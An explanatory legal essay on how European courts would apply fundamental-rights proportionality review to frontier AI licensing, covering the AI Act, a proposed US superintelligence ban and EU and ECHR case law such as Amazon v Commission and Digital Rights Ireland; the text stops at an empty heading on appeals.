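# Fundamental rights and frontier AI licensing under European proportionality review

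## What would frontier AI licensing forbid, and how do European courts test it?

Frontier AI licensing requires a developer to get official permission before it trains, releases or publishes one of the most capable AI models. Doing so without permission is unlawful. Under most product law, a company can sell a product without prior approval as long as it follows the rules, and an authority steps in afterwards if the rules are broken. European states already require prior permission for nuclear plants, new medicines and genetically modified crops. In 2026, legislators in the United States proposed the same for advanced AI because they feared that a sufficiently capable model could cause a catastrophe or help someone cause one.

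In Europe, such a law would restrict rights protected by the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter) and the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR). The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and binds member states when they implement EU law. The ECHR binds 46 states, including several outside the EU. Most of these rights are not absolute. A legislature may restrict the freedom to run a business or to publish research if the restriction is proportionate, meaning roughly that it serves a good enough aim and limits freedom no more than that aim requires. No European court has ruled on an AI licence, so any forecast is an inference from cases on other subjects, and it depends heavily on exactly what the law forbids.

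### Four measures

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), a policy document by a group of independent experts, defines frontier AI as the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. A general-purpose model can do varied tasks, such as writing code, translating and answering medical questions, so a model that only reads X-rays does not qualify. Because the most capable systems change over time, a statute cannot simply list the models it covers and needs a proxy instead. One proxy is the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can estimate in advance but which tracks danger only loosely. Tests of what the model can do track danger more closely, but nobody can run them until the model exists.

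Four measures serve as test cases from here on. The narrowest is a deployment licence, which bars a developer from offering a model to users until an authority has approved it. Before approval, the developer could still train and test the model and use it in-house, even to help build the next one, but could not sell access to it or put it into a product. Outside researchers could not study the model through a public interface, though the developer's own staff could still study it. Users would have to rely on older models while the authority decided, and would have no lawful access to the new one if the authority refused approval.

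A training licence applies earlier, forbidding anyone to train a model above a set size or capability without permission. In training, a model learns from data by adjusting a very large set of numbers, which for a frontier model takes a data centre and a great deal of money. A developer without a licence could not start the work on which its business depends. A university consortium with enough computing power would also need a licence, unless the law exempted it. Users would lose a product that was never made, and they may find that loss hard to prove to a judge because nobody can say what the model would have done for them.

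A capability limit bans building models beyond a stated level of ability, either permanently or temporarily (a pause), and developers cannot apply for a licence to exceed it. A developer that could pass any safety test would still have to stop at the limit. Researchers could not build or examine systems beyond it, even to find out whether such systems can be made safe. Users would keep access to all models below the limit.

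The last of the four, a publication restriction, would forbid anyone to publish certain AI research, code or model weights without permission. Model weights are the numbers produced by training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. A company that gives its models away could no longer do so freely. A researcher would have to submit a paper on, say, a more efficient training method to an official before posting it, and might have to remove parts. Users could not download a restricted model and adapt it on their own machines. This is also the only one of the four that could easily apply to an individual working on a laptop without a company.

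### What EU law already requires

The EU's AI law is not a licensing law. The European Commission's *AI Act* page, an overview of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, describes four levels of risk based on what people use AI systems for. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The ninth prohibition, which takes effect in December 2026, covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Each of the Act's outright bans concerns a use or a specific kind of output, and none forbids building a model because it is too capable.

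The AI Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter. Article 51 places a model in the strictest class, models "with systemic risk", if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because such capabilities are hard to establish, the Act presumes them for any model trained with more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and can change the threshold as technology advances.

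Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some relief for open-source models. Article 55 adds four duties for models classified as having systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack. After notifying the Commission, the provider may train and release the model without waiting for an answer. Much research before release falls outside the Act's scope.

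The Commission's power comes afterwards. Under Article 93, it may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. According to Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, the Commission gained the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures on 2 August 2026.

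An Article 93 withdrawal and a refused deployment licence can both leave a company with a model it may not sell, but they differ in what happens when the authority does nothing. Under the AI Act, the model stays on the market until the Commission has built a case against it, whereas a licensing regime would keep it off until the developer had shown why it should be allowed. An understaffed authority would therefore block releases just by being slow. A licensing authority would also have to adopt a standard of safety. Martino Lena points out that providers still partly define for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when testing may stop. A regulator with powers of correction can tolerate that for a while. One that has to approve or refuse each application could not, because a company it refused would ask a court to review the standard it used.

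### What politicians proposed in 2026

The push for stricter rules in Europe has so far produced speeches and declarations. In her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, called on Europe to "pace the frontier". Soares and Jahangir (2026) recount in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* that she warned of AI-enabled hacking and of models that improve themselves, pointed to recent incidents with AI agents, and said that the chief executives of leading companies themselves want to slow down. She committed to much less. The European Commission's own list of initiatives from the speech, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), includes a plan to bring the main frontier labs together to discuss how Europe can support the industry's pacing efforts, and continued work with partner countries on model evaluation and early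 warning, but no licence.

Members of the European Parliament gave the idea a mixed reception, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). Sceptics noted that most of the leading developers are based outside Europe. A company could turn this political objection into a legal one by arguing in court that a European licence does little for safety while others build the same models elsewhere. Policy experts criticised the speech for different reasons. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Euronews that Brussels still lacked clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing the rhetoric of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, copied "almost wholesale".

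Less than a week later, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission went further and called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mandatory testing falls short of licensing, because a law can require developers to test and report without giving anyone the power to refuse permission.

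A detailed model of a strict licence has to come from Washington, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (also known as the Ban Superintelligence Act) on 23 September 2026. The bill combines three of the four measures. It would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence, which is a capability limit, and pause work on advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, the figure at which the EU's presumption begins. The pause would start at once and end only when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company wanting to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

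The charter is both a training licence and a deployment licence. Firms would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, adds that the secretary of the department could adjust the definition of "advanced" as the technology changes and would have complete access to the labs' digital and physical infrastructure. Penalties would include prison terms of up to 20 years.

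The ban's scope depends on how it defines superintelligence. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that preceded the bill, Sanders and Casar included systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. By Stan's account, the bill's text requires a system to exceed human performance in most domains or tasks. Under the earlier wording, the ban would start at human-level performance and also cover systems that someone could easily modify to reach it. A developer deciding whether to begin a training run would need to know which definition applies. So would a judge, because a European court asks whether people can tell from a law what it forbids.

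The bill is not close to becoming law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Congress under Republican control. The November elections then produced an incoming Democratic majority, and Wilkins describes the bill as gaining support, though it is unclear whether moderate Democrats will back it. Senate negotiators have meanwhile discussed a milder design. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report of a draft under which the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could contest the decision in federal court. This is closer to Article 93 than to a charter, because release remains lawful unless the government objects. No European court would review either American text, but both show what a European legislature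 might copy.

### Two courts and the ways into them

The Court of Justice of the European Union sits in Luxembourg and consists of the Court of Justice and, below it, the General Court. It applies the Charter and can annul EU laws and decisions. The European Court of Human Rights sits in Strasbourg, belongs to the Council of Europe rather than the EU, and applies the ECHR. It can find that a state has violated the ECHR and may award compensation, but it cannot strike down a law and leaves the state to remedy the violation.

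A developer whose licence application the Commission had refused would have the simplest route to court. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets any natural or legal person, wherever they are based, challenge a decision addressed to them before the General Court in Luxembourg within two months. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, is established in the Cayman Islands and used this route to contest its designation as a "gatekeeper" under the EU's Digital Markets Act. The court rejected its challenge on the merits in 2024. An American AI company could challenge a refused licence in the same way.

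A private party would find it much harder to challenge the licensing law itself. Someone to whom an act is not addressed must show "individual concern", which since *Plaumann v Commission* (1963) has meant being affected because of attributes that set the person apart from everyone else. Being one of five companies in the world able to train such a model would probably not be enough, because others could in principle join them. The Treaty has an easier route for "regulatory acts", but in *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (2013), a case seal hunters and traders brought against an EU ban on seal products, the Court of Justice held that this category does not include legislation. Member state governments do not have to show individual concern. Poland challenged part of the EU's copyright directive on the ground that it endangered internet users' freedom of expression, and the Court examined the argument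 in full in 2022 before rejecting it. A member state with an AI industry to defend could bring a similar challenge on behalf of its developers.

Researchers and users would normally have to start in a national court. If a case there turns on whether an EU law is valid, and the judge has serious doubts, the judge must refer the question to the Court of Justice under Article 267 of the Treaty, because only that court may declare EU law invalid. Such challenges can involve many people. *Digital Rights Ireland*, the case that struck down the EU's data retention directive in 2014, came from a campaign group in the Irish High Court and more than 11,000 applicants before Austria's Constitutional Court. The difficulty is finding a national dispute. A researcher whom a national authority had forbidden to publish would have one, but a user who merely wanted access to an unlicensed model might struggle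 to find anything to sue over.

Any person, company or group that claims to be a victim of a violation by one of the 46 states can apply to the Strasbourg court, but they must first exhaust domestic remedies and then apply within four months. The EU is not a party to the Convention, so the court's review would depend on who refused the licence and how much discretion they had. If the Commission alone refused it, no state would have acted, and in *Connolly v 15 Member States* (2008) the court declined to hold member states responsible for a dispute of that sort. If a national authority refused it because EU law left no choice, *Bosphorus v Ireland* (2005) would apply. In that case Ireland had impounded an aircraft leased by a Turkish airline, as an EU regulation required, and the court presumed that the EU's protection of rights was adequate unless the applicant could show it to be manifestly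 deficient. The court would carry out its ordinary review only if the national authority had real discretion.

The United Kingdom has left the EU but is still a party to the Convention, so a British licence could be challenged in the Strasbourg court but not in the Luxembourg court. If an EU member state tried to introduce its own licence, opponents would probably first object that the AI Act has already harmonised the field and leaves no room for national additions.

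### The test, on one refused model

Suppose the EU adopts a deployment licence for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A company in Lyon trains such a model and applies for a licence, but the authority refuses because the company cannot show that the model would not help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company challenges the refusal in court in Luxembourg, relying on the freedom to conduct a business under Article 16 of the Charter. The court then tests the refusal under Article 52(1).

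The judges first ask whether there is an interference, meaning a measure that restricts the exercise of the right and therefore needs justification. There plainly is one here, because the company may not sell what it has built. It could have complained even about the duty to apply, since needing permission is a restriction even if permission is granted.

The interference must have a basis in law, and the law must be clear enough for people to foresee its consequences, a standard the Strasbourg court set out in *Sunday Times v United Kingdom* (1979). The threshold of 10^25 operations is clear enough for the company to foresee how it applies, but the company would have a decent argument against a clause that lets the authority refuse any model posing "unacceptable risk" without defining the term. In *Analir* (2001), on Spanish permits for ferry services, the Court of Justice required an authorisation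 scheme to rest on objective criteria that companies know in advance. An adjustable threshold of the American kind could meet that requirement if the authority published each change before applying it.

Courts next ask whether the measure respects the essence of the right, the core that no limitation may take away, however good its aim. They seldom find that a measure fails this test, but the Court of Justice did in *Schrems* (2015), when it held that legislation giving public authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications compromised the essence of the right to private life. The Lyon company's argument from essence would very probably fail. Its freedom to do business is narrower, but it can still sell its other models, and it can improve this one and apply again.

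Licensing must also have a legitimate aim. Preventing a biological attack qualifies under public security and public health, and the company would be unwise to contest that. The likelihood of an attack does not matter much at this stage.

Suitability requires that the measure help to achieve its aim. The company's first serious argument is that keeping the French model off the market protects nobody, because a foreign developer has published the weights of a comparable model and anyone can download them. Whether this argument succeeds depends partly on how the legislature drafted the law. A measure need not remove a danger entirely, but it must pursue its aim consistently. In *Hartlauer* (2009), the Court of Justice found an Austrian scheme unsuitable because it required new dental clinics to obtain authorisation based on local need but let group practices offering the same services open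 without it. A licensing law that covered paid services but exempted free downloads would face the same objection. The authority has a stronger case if the law covers both and some foreign copies still reach users.

Under necessity, the court asks whether a less restrictive measure would achieve the aim equally well. The company can point to an existing one, the AI Act, under which it would release the model, report incidents and face a recall if necessary. In *Schecke* (2010) the Court of Justice struck down rules requiring the names of individual farm subsidy recipients to be published online, largely because the EU institutions had not considered milder ways of being transparent. Whether the AI Act would work equally well depends on how the model is released. If the Lyon model runs only on the company's servers, the company can switch it off within minutes, and a supervised release to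 vetted customers might look nearly as safe as a refusal. If the company intends to publish the weights, a recall is worthless because the copies are out of reach. No court has decided the point, but it seems a strong inference that a licence is easier to defend as necessary for open weights than for a hosted service.

The last step is balancing, in which the court compares the burden on the right with the benefit to the aim. The burden depends on the company's lost revenue, the length of the delay and the prospects of a new application. The benefit depends on the size of the harm, its probability and how much of that probability the refusal removes. The authority cannot measure the last two precisely, and the company will argue that it is losing its business because of a guess. The hardest question in the review is how a court should treat a harm that is enormous, disputed and unprecedented.

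The Court of Justice often combines the necessity and balancing steps. The European Court of Human Rights considers much of the second half of the test under a single question, whether the interference was "necessary in a democratic society". The Lyon company would also have to base its case there on property or expression, because the Convention has no general freedom to conduct a business.

Judges apply these steps more strictly in some cases than in others. When a law rests on complex technical or economic choices, the Court of Justice often asks only whether the measure is manifestly inappropriate, meaning plainly unsuited to its aim, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg leaves national authorities some room for judgment, which it calls a margin of appreciation. Under that standard, the Lyon company would probably lose on suitability and might well lose on necessity. If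 the same authority had forbidden a scientist to publish a paper about the model, the judges would follow the same steps but would probably review the ban much more strictly at each one.

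## What makes one right weigh more than another in a European court?

Neither the Charter nor the ECHR ranks the rights that an AI licence would restrict. Both contain a few absolute rights, such as the prohibition of torture, which no public interest can override. The rest are qualified, so a legislature may restrict them for a good enough reason. Some national constitutions do rank rights. *The Essence of Rights* (Tridimas and Gentile, 2019) describes Sweden's as a hierarchy of absolute rights, rights that parliament can curtail only by a special procedure, and rights that an ordinary law can limit. The Charter has a single limitation clause, Article 52(1), which applies whether a newspaper or a cement manufacturer claims the right.

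The results still differ fairly consistently. Companies that invoke their freedom to do business to challenge EU regulation usually lose, while people who invoke privacy to challenge mass surveillance have won some of the court's best-known cases. The difference comes partly from the legal texts and partly from how judges apply them.

### The wording of the rights

The Charter (European Union, 2016) protects the freedom to do business in qualified terms. Article 16 recognises that freedom "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices", so a company that invokes it against a law is relying on a freedom whose definition already refers to law. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the Court of Justice relied on Article 16's wording when it accepted that public authorities may intervene in business in many ways. The right to strike has a similar qualification. Article 17 protects property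 in firmer terms and provides compensation for anyone the state deprives of a possession, but it also allows the law to regulate how owners use their property.

The freedoms of research and expression are worded much more strongly. Under Article 13, scientific research "shall be free of constraint". Article 11 protects the freedom to receive and impart information "without interference by public authority and regardless of frontiers". Taken literally, either sentence would rule out a publication restriction, but courts do not read them that way, because Article 52(1) applies to these freedoms too. The prohibition of torture in Article 4 is worded no more emphatically, but it is absolute because its counterpart in the ECHR allows no exceptions, even in wartime.

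A strongly worded right can therefore still be limited, but the wording affects which side must explain itself first. A scientist can treat any constraint as an exception that the state must explain, whereas a company must explain why a particular regulation goes beyond what Article 16 already allows for.

### Rights with a counterpart in the ECHR

Under Article 52(3) of the Charter, a Charter right that corresponds to an ECHR right has the same meaning and scope, though EU law may give it more protection. The official Explanations to the Charter, reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Scope and interpretation of rights and principles*, list the matching articles. The list includes freedom of expression and the right to property but not the freedom to conduct a business or the freedom of research, although the Explanations elsewhere derive the freedom of research mainly from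 freedom of thought and expression.

The Court of Justice must protect free expression at least as strongly as the Strasbourg court, which examines bans imposed before publication with particular care. It therefore could not let officials vet AI papers before publication and review their decisions only lightly. No Strasbourg case law on business freedom would prevent it from reviewing limits on a company's freedom to sell a model that lightly. Researchers fall between the two, because one who wants to publish a result can rely on this minimum protection, while one who only wants to run an experiment has a weaker claim to it.

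Lawyers disagree about how firm the floor is. *The Relationship Between the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention* (2015), an analysis of the text and drafting history of Article 52(3), concludes that Strasbourg judgments do not strictly bind the Court of Justice. The Charter's Explanations, however, treat Strasbourg case law as part of what determines a right's meaning, and the Court of Justice took that approach when interpreting the right to family life in *McB* (2010). A government defending a publication restriction would be rash to rest its case on the 2015 argument.

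A counterpart in the ECHR also strengthens a right only as far as the ECHR itself protects it. The ECHR's property clause leaves states free to enforce the laws they deem necessary to control the use of property in the general interest. An AI company that owns its chips and model weights therefore has only a low minimum level of protection for its property rights.

### How serious the interference is

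A right carries more weight when the state interferes with it more seriously. In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), Spanish police wanted the names of people who had activated SIM cards in a stolen phone. The Court of Justice held that this revealed little about anyone's private life, so investigating an ordinary crime was enough to justify access. Had the data allowed precise conclusions about people's lives, only serious crime would have justified it.

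The interference in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) was at the other extreme. An EU directive required telephone and internet companies to store data on who had contacted whom, when and from where, for at least six months. It covered every subscriber, including people with no connection to any crime, and so interfered with the rights of "practically the entire European population". The Court of Justice called the interference particularly serious, partly because people who do not know when the authorities are using their data may feel constantly watched.

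A list ranking rights from strong to weak would therefore predict little about an AI case without a description of the measure. A duty to notify an authority before a training run would give a developer some paperwork, while an indefinite pause could put it out of business. If a law imposed such a pause and also made scientists wait two weeks before posting certain papers, the government might well find the business claim harder to answer, even though the right to research is more strongly worded. The number of people affected also matters, but a restriction that slightly inconveniences millions of users is not obviously graver than one that ends a few people's life's work, and the courts have no formula for comparing them.

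### How closely the judges look

Under the manifestly inappropriate standard, the Court of Justice usually does not overrule a legislature, even when it thinks the legislature has probably made a mistake. In *Philip Morris Brands* (2016), for example, it upheld the EU's 2014 tobacco directive, which tobacco companies had challenged on several grounds. *Breaking through the foul and ugly mists of vapours* (2018), a study of the directive, notes that the court defended the directive's proportionality by pointing to the legislature's broad discretion over political, economic and social choices. Judges applying this standard do not consider whether they would have chosen the same rule, so a company that shows only that experts disagree about the rule will lose.

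*Digital Rights Ireland* limited this deference. In paragraph 47, the court held that the legislature's discretion may be narrower when a law interferes with fundamental rights, depending on the area concerned, the nature of the right, the nature and seriousness of the interference, and its purpose. Because data protection is important to protecting private life and the interference was wide and serious, the court reviewed the directive strictly and struck it down.

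Strict review led the judges to ask how the directive was designed as well as whether it served its aim. They accepted that stored data helps investigators, and they did not mind that some criminals would use services the directive did not cover. They also accepted that fighting terrorism was of the utmost importance, but held that even so fundamental an aim could not by itself make the measure necessary. The directive required no link between the people whose data companies stored and any threat to public security. It set no objective criterion limiting which officials could see the data, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access first. Under the lenient standard, the judges might have upheld the directive despite all these defects.

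A frontier AI licence would fall under both lines of cases, because it rests on disputed technical forecasts and also restricts fundamental rights. The court would probably review different parts of the law differently, deferring to the legislature on a computing threshold for commercial models but scrutinising a ban on publication much more closely. This is an inference, but *Philip Morris Brands* gives it some support. The tobacco companies in that case also complained that the directive restricted what they could print on their packets. The court treated that complaint separately, under freedom of expression, and held that the legislature's discretion varies with the aim of the restriction and the kind of activity it affects. The companies lost that argument as well, since advertising a harmful product is among the least protected kinds of expression.

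Courts can strike down a law even under lenient review. In *Spain v Council* (2006), the Court of Justice annulled a reform of EU cotton subsidies under the manifestly inappropriate standard because the Council, whose figures left out certain labour costs, could not show that it had considered all the relevant facts. Even a legislature with wide discretion would run a similar risk if it copied the threshold of 10^25 operations into a licensing law without studying who would be covered.

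### The margin of appreciation

The Strasbourg court defers to national authorities through the margin of appreciation because, as it explained in *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), they know their country's circumstances better than an international judge does. The Court of Justice took its list of factors in paragraph 47 from a Strasbourg judgment on the margin, *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), so the two courts consider much the same factors.

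The margin of appreciation narrows when a measure affects something intimate or central to a person's identity, and when it restricts political debate. It widens for economic and social policy, and where European states disagree about a moral question. *Evans v United Kingdom* (2007) concerned a British law that let a man prevent his former partner from using their frozen embryos. The court allowed a wide margin, citing sensitive ethical issues, fast-moving science and the lack of common ground among states. A government defending an AI licence could make almost the same arguments about AI.

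Opponents of licensing would cite *S. and Marper*, in which British police had indefinitely kept the fingerprints and DNA of people who had not been convicted. The court found a violation and observed that a state claiming a pioneer role in new technology bears special responsibility for striking the right balance. It also gave weight to the fact that no other member of the Council of Europe went so far. If the United Kingdom became the first member to license frontier models, either side could cite the inaction of the other 45. That inaction might show that Europe has no settled view of the danger, which would widen the state's margin of appreciation, or that milder rules are enough, which would narrow it.

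A state can strengthen its case by legislating carefully. In *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013), the court upheld a ban on political advertising on television by nine votes to eight, although political speech normally gets the strongest protection. It gave considerable weight to how carefully Parliament and the British courts had examined the ban. A wide margin may not last, however. In *S.H. v Austria* (2011), the court accepted Austria's limits on egg and sperm donation but told it to keep them under review as science and law developed. An AI capability limit that nobody had revisited for ten years would be harder to defend than a new one.

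### The essence of a right

Under the Charter, courts do not defer on measures that breach the essence of a right. The leading case is *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015). Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained that the company was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could reach it. The Court of Justice declared invalid the Commission decision that had allowed such transfers. It held that generalised access to the content of messages breached the essence of the right to private life, and that a law giving people no legal remedy to see, correct or erase their data fails to respect the essence of the right to judicial protection.

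The retention directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* respected the essence of privacy because it did not let the authorities read what people wrote or said. The Court of Justice still found it disproportionate.

On one reading of these cases, essence is a separate limit that judges apply before any weighing, and a law that crosses it falls whatever the government's reasons. Article 52(1) supports this reading by listing respect for essence alongside proportionality, and so does *Schrems*, where the court did not weigh American security interests. Tridimas and Gentile agree that this is the better reading of the text, but they doubt that judges can follow it. Deciding what belongs to the core of a right means looking at the purposes of the right and of the restriction, and at the circumstances, which is already a form of balancing. Their best evidence is *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), in which the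 court described stored traffic data as no less sensitive than the content of messages, yet placed only the content within the essence.

The Strasbourg court's case law further supports their doubts. The ECHR does not mention the essence of rights, but the court's judges often use the idea. Brucher (2025), in *Unpacking the uses of the 'essence of rights' in ECtHR case law*, studied the judgments from 2013 to 2022 that refer to it and found the court moving between a fixed "hard core" and a "soft core" that depends on the circumstances. She also found that the idea can help governments. In some ambiguous judgments, the court seems to find no violation merely because the essence survived, without asking whether the measure was proportionate. In others, the court gives the state a wider margin of appreciation because the essence is untouched, as it did when a British railway workers' union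 challenged a ban on sympathy strikes. A company that unsuccessfully argues that a measure violates the essence of a right may therefore make the rest of its case harder to win.

Tobacco firms have claimed that packaging laws take away the essence of their intellectual property, as Husovec (2019) recounts in *Essence of Intellectual Property Rights under Art 17(2) of the EU Charter*. An AI developer facing a total ban on training frontier models would surely make a similar claim about its business, since from its point of view nothing might be left. Tridimas and Gentile explain that a court can hardly adopt that point of view, because prison defeats a prisoner's liberty by definition and every prison sentence would then breach the essence of the right to liberty. They would look instead at what remains after the restriction. The developer could still sell its existing models, train smaller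 ones and use its data centres for other work, so the essence of business freedom and of property would very probably survive.

Scientific research gives the ban's opponents a better argument, because a permanent capability limit would stop every scientist in Europe, including safety researchers, from investigating a question. But Article 3 of the Charter prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings, so the Charter's drafters evidently thought that research could remain free while one technique was banned. The comparison is imperfect, since cloning a person is closer to a medical procedure than to a field of study, and the Charter itself contains the cloning exception. Even so, a scientist barred only from training the largest models could study existing ones, develop theory and experiment at a smaller scale. A court would probably call that restriction a very serious interference and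 then ask whether it was proportionate. A ban on training AI models of any size would prohibit even a student's exercise on a laptop and leave little of machine learning as an experimental science, so the argument that it violated the essence of the right would have a real chance.

A licensing law is more likely to breach the essence of a right through its procedure than through its ban on training. If a rejected developer could not challenge the authority's refusal in court, the second holding in *Schrems* would apply almost directly, however dangerous the model was.

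## How much does the freedom to conduct a business protect an AI developer?

Article 16 of the Charter protects the freedom to carry on an economic or commercial activity, the freedom of contract and free competition. Freedom of contract includes choosing whom to do business with and what to charge. An AI developer exercises these freedoms when it rents a data centre, trains a model and sells access to it, so a company refused a licence would almost certainly invoke Article 16 first. It would easily establish an interference but probably lose, as Amazon did in November 2025 when it challenged the duties that EU law places on the largest online platforms.

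### What counts as an interference

In *Amazon EU v Commission*, the General Court (2025) held that a measure interferes with business freedom if it obliges a company to take steps that may cost a significant amount, considerably affect how it organises its activities, or require difficult and complex technical solutions. The company does not need cost figures at this stage, because the court asks only whether the steps "may" be costly.

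All four measures introduced at the start meet this test. A deployment licence requires a developer to prepare evidence of safety and to wait to sell a finished model while officials study it. A training licence requires that work earlier, and the developer may have to pay for chips and engineers it cannot yet use. A capability limit involves less paperwork, but the General Court also described business freedom as the right to use one's economic, technical and financial resources freely. A ban on using a data centre for its most valuable purpose restricts that right more directly than a reporting duty does.

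A publication restriction interferes with the business of a company that gives away model weights to attract customers for its paid services. But a student who posts code for free has no business to protect and would have to rely on the freedoms of research and expression.

### Amazon's challenge

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, imposes extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", pay for an independent audit, offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling, publish a searchable database of their advertisements, give vetted researchers access to data and pay the Commission a supervisory fee. The Commission designated Amazon's online store in April 2023. Amazon argued that the law was invalid, but did not dispute that the store had more than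 45 million users, as its own published figures showed.

Private companies can rarely challenge EU legislation directly, but Amazon challenged it indirectly under Article 277 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A company contesting a decision addressed to it may argue that the law behind the decision is unlawful, and if the court agrees, it will annul the decision. A developer refused a licence could challenge the licensing law in the same way.

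Amazon first argued that marketplaces cannot cause systemic risks because they are not interconnected as banks are. The General Court replied that the Digital Services Act addresses risks to society as a whole that could affect a significant part of the EU's population, whether or not the companies causing them form a system. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's case analysis, *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission*, describes this as the first judgment to clarify the term "systemic risk". Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, argues that the comparison with banking still holds at a more general level. Both bodies of law single out the largest actors and impose duties on them before any harm occurs, and courts review both leniently. A frontier AI licence would fit that description, although the AI Act defines systemic risk in its own way.

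Amazon also argued that milder rules would have worked. In paragraph 79, the court held that a law infringes business freedom only if it is manifestly inappropriate to its aim, so showing that the legislature could have chosen something less restrictive does not prove a breach. The company in Lyon could therefore lose even if it is right that the AI Act's milder rules would protect the public as well as a licence would.

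Amazon's argument about cost also failed. It gave no estimate of what changing its computer systems would cost, and the court noted that consumer protection can justify even substantial losses for some companies. The court added that the law would not be invalid merely because the Commission had underestimated the costs in its impact assessment. A developer should therefore bring detailed evidence of its losses, but even that may not be enough, because preventing a biological attack can presumably justify substantial losses if consumer protection can.

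### The numerical threshold

Amazon proposed replacing the fixed threshold with qualitative criteria, or with a presumption that a company could rebut. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria when it drafted the law and rejected them because judging platforms case by case would be slower, costlier and less certain. The General Court accepted this and found that Amazon's alternative would delay the duties and use up resources the Commission needed for its other tasks.

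A threshold based on computing power is easier to criticise than one based on user numbers, which directly measure how many people a platform can expose to illegal goods. Computing power is only a loose proxy for danger. Under lenient review, however, a developer would have to show that the link between computing power and danger was plainly inadequate.

A court is also likely to tolerate an inaccurate threshold more readily if crossing it leads to an examination rather than an automatic ban. Under a licensing law, the threshold would only decide who has to apply, and the authority would then examine each model individually. Under a pause defined by computing power, any model above the threshold would be unlawful, however harmless, so an inaccurate threshold would do more damage.

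The AI Act already uses the kind of presumption Amazon wanted, since a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 operations may argue that the model does not belong in the strictest class. If a licensing law kept that option, courts would have to decide how strong the provider's evidence must be. ByteDance's appeal against its designation under the Digital Markets Act raises the same issue. In October 2026, Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice in that case, proposed requiring a "high degree of plausibility", which is more than mere doubt but less than near certainty (Schrepel, 2026, *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*). The opinion does not bind the court.

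### Amazon's other rights

Amazon argued that the law breached its right to equal treatment under Article 20 by treating it like social networks, which it said were riskier, and unlike smaller marketplaces and ordinary online retailers, which it said were similar. The General Court asked only whether the distinctions were arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate. It found that a retailer generally knows what information it publishes, whereas Amazon's store carries information from several million sellers. Amazon also claimed that illegal goods were more common on small marketplaces. The court replied that large marketplaces could still expose many people to illegal content in future, even if they had checked their listings well so far. A court would probably give a similar answer to an AI company that asked for an exemption because its earlier models had caused no harm.

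The court held under Article 17, on property, that the duties were administrative burdens that did not take away Amazon's ownership of its platform. Under Article 11, on freedom of expression, it accepted that having to offer recommendations without profiling restricted how Amazon could present products, but found the restriction justified because the expression was commercial and the legislature had wide discretion.

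The review was stricter under Article 7, which protects private life and, to some extent, a company's confidential information. The court asked whether the disclosure duties were strictly necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure could reasonably achieve the aim equally well. Amazon still lost, partly because the law did not require it to publish what it considered its most sensitive information, how successful its advertisements were. But showing that a less restrictive alternative exists might be enough to establish a breach of Article 7, even though it is not enough under Article 16. A developer ordered to hand over its training methods would do well to rely on both articles.

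### The appeals

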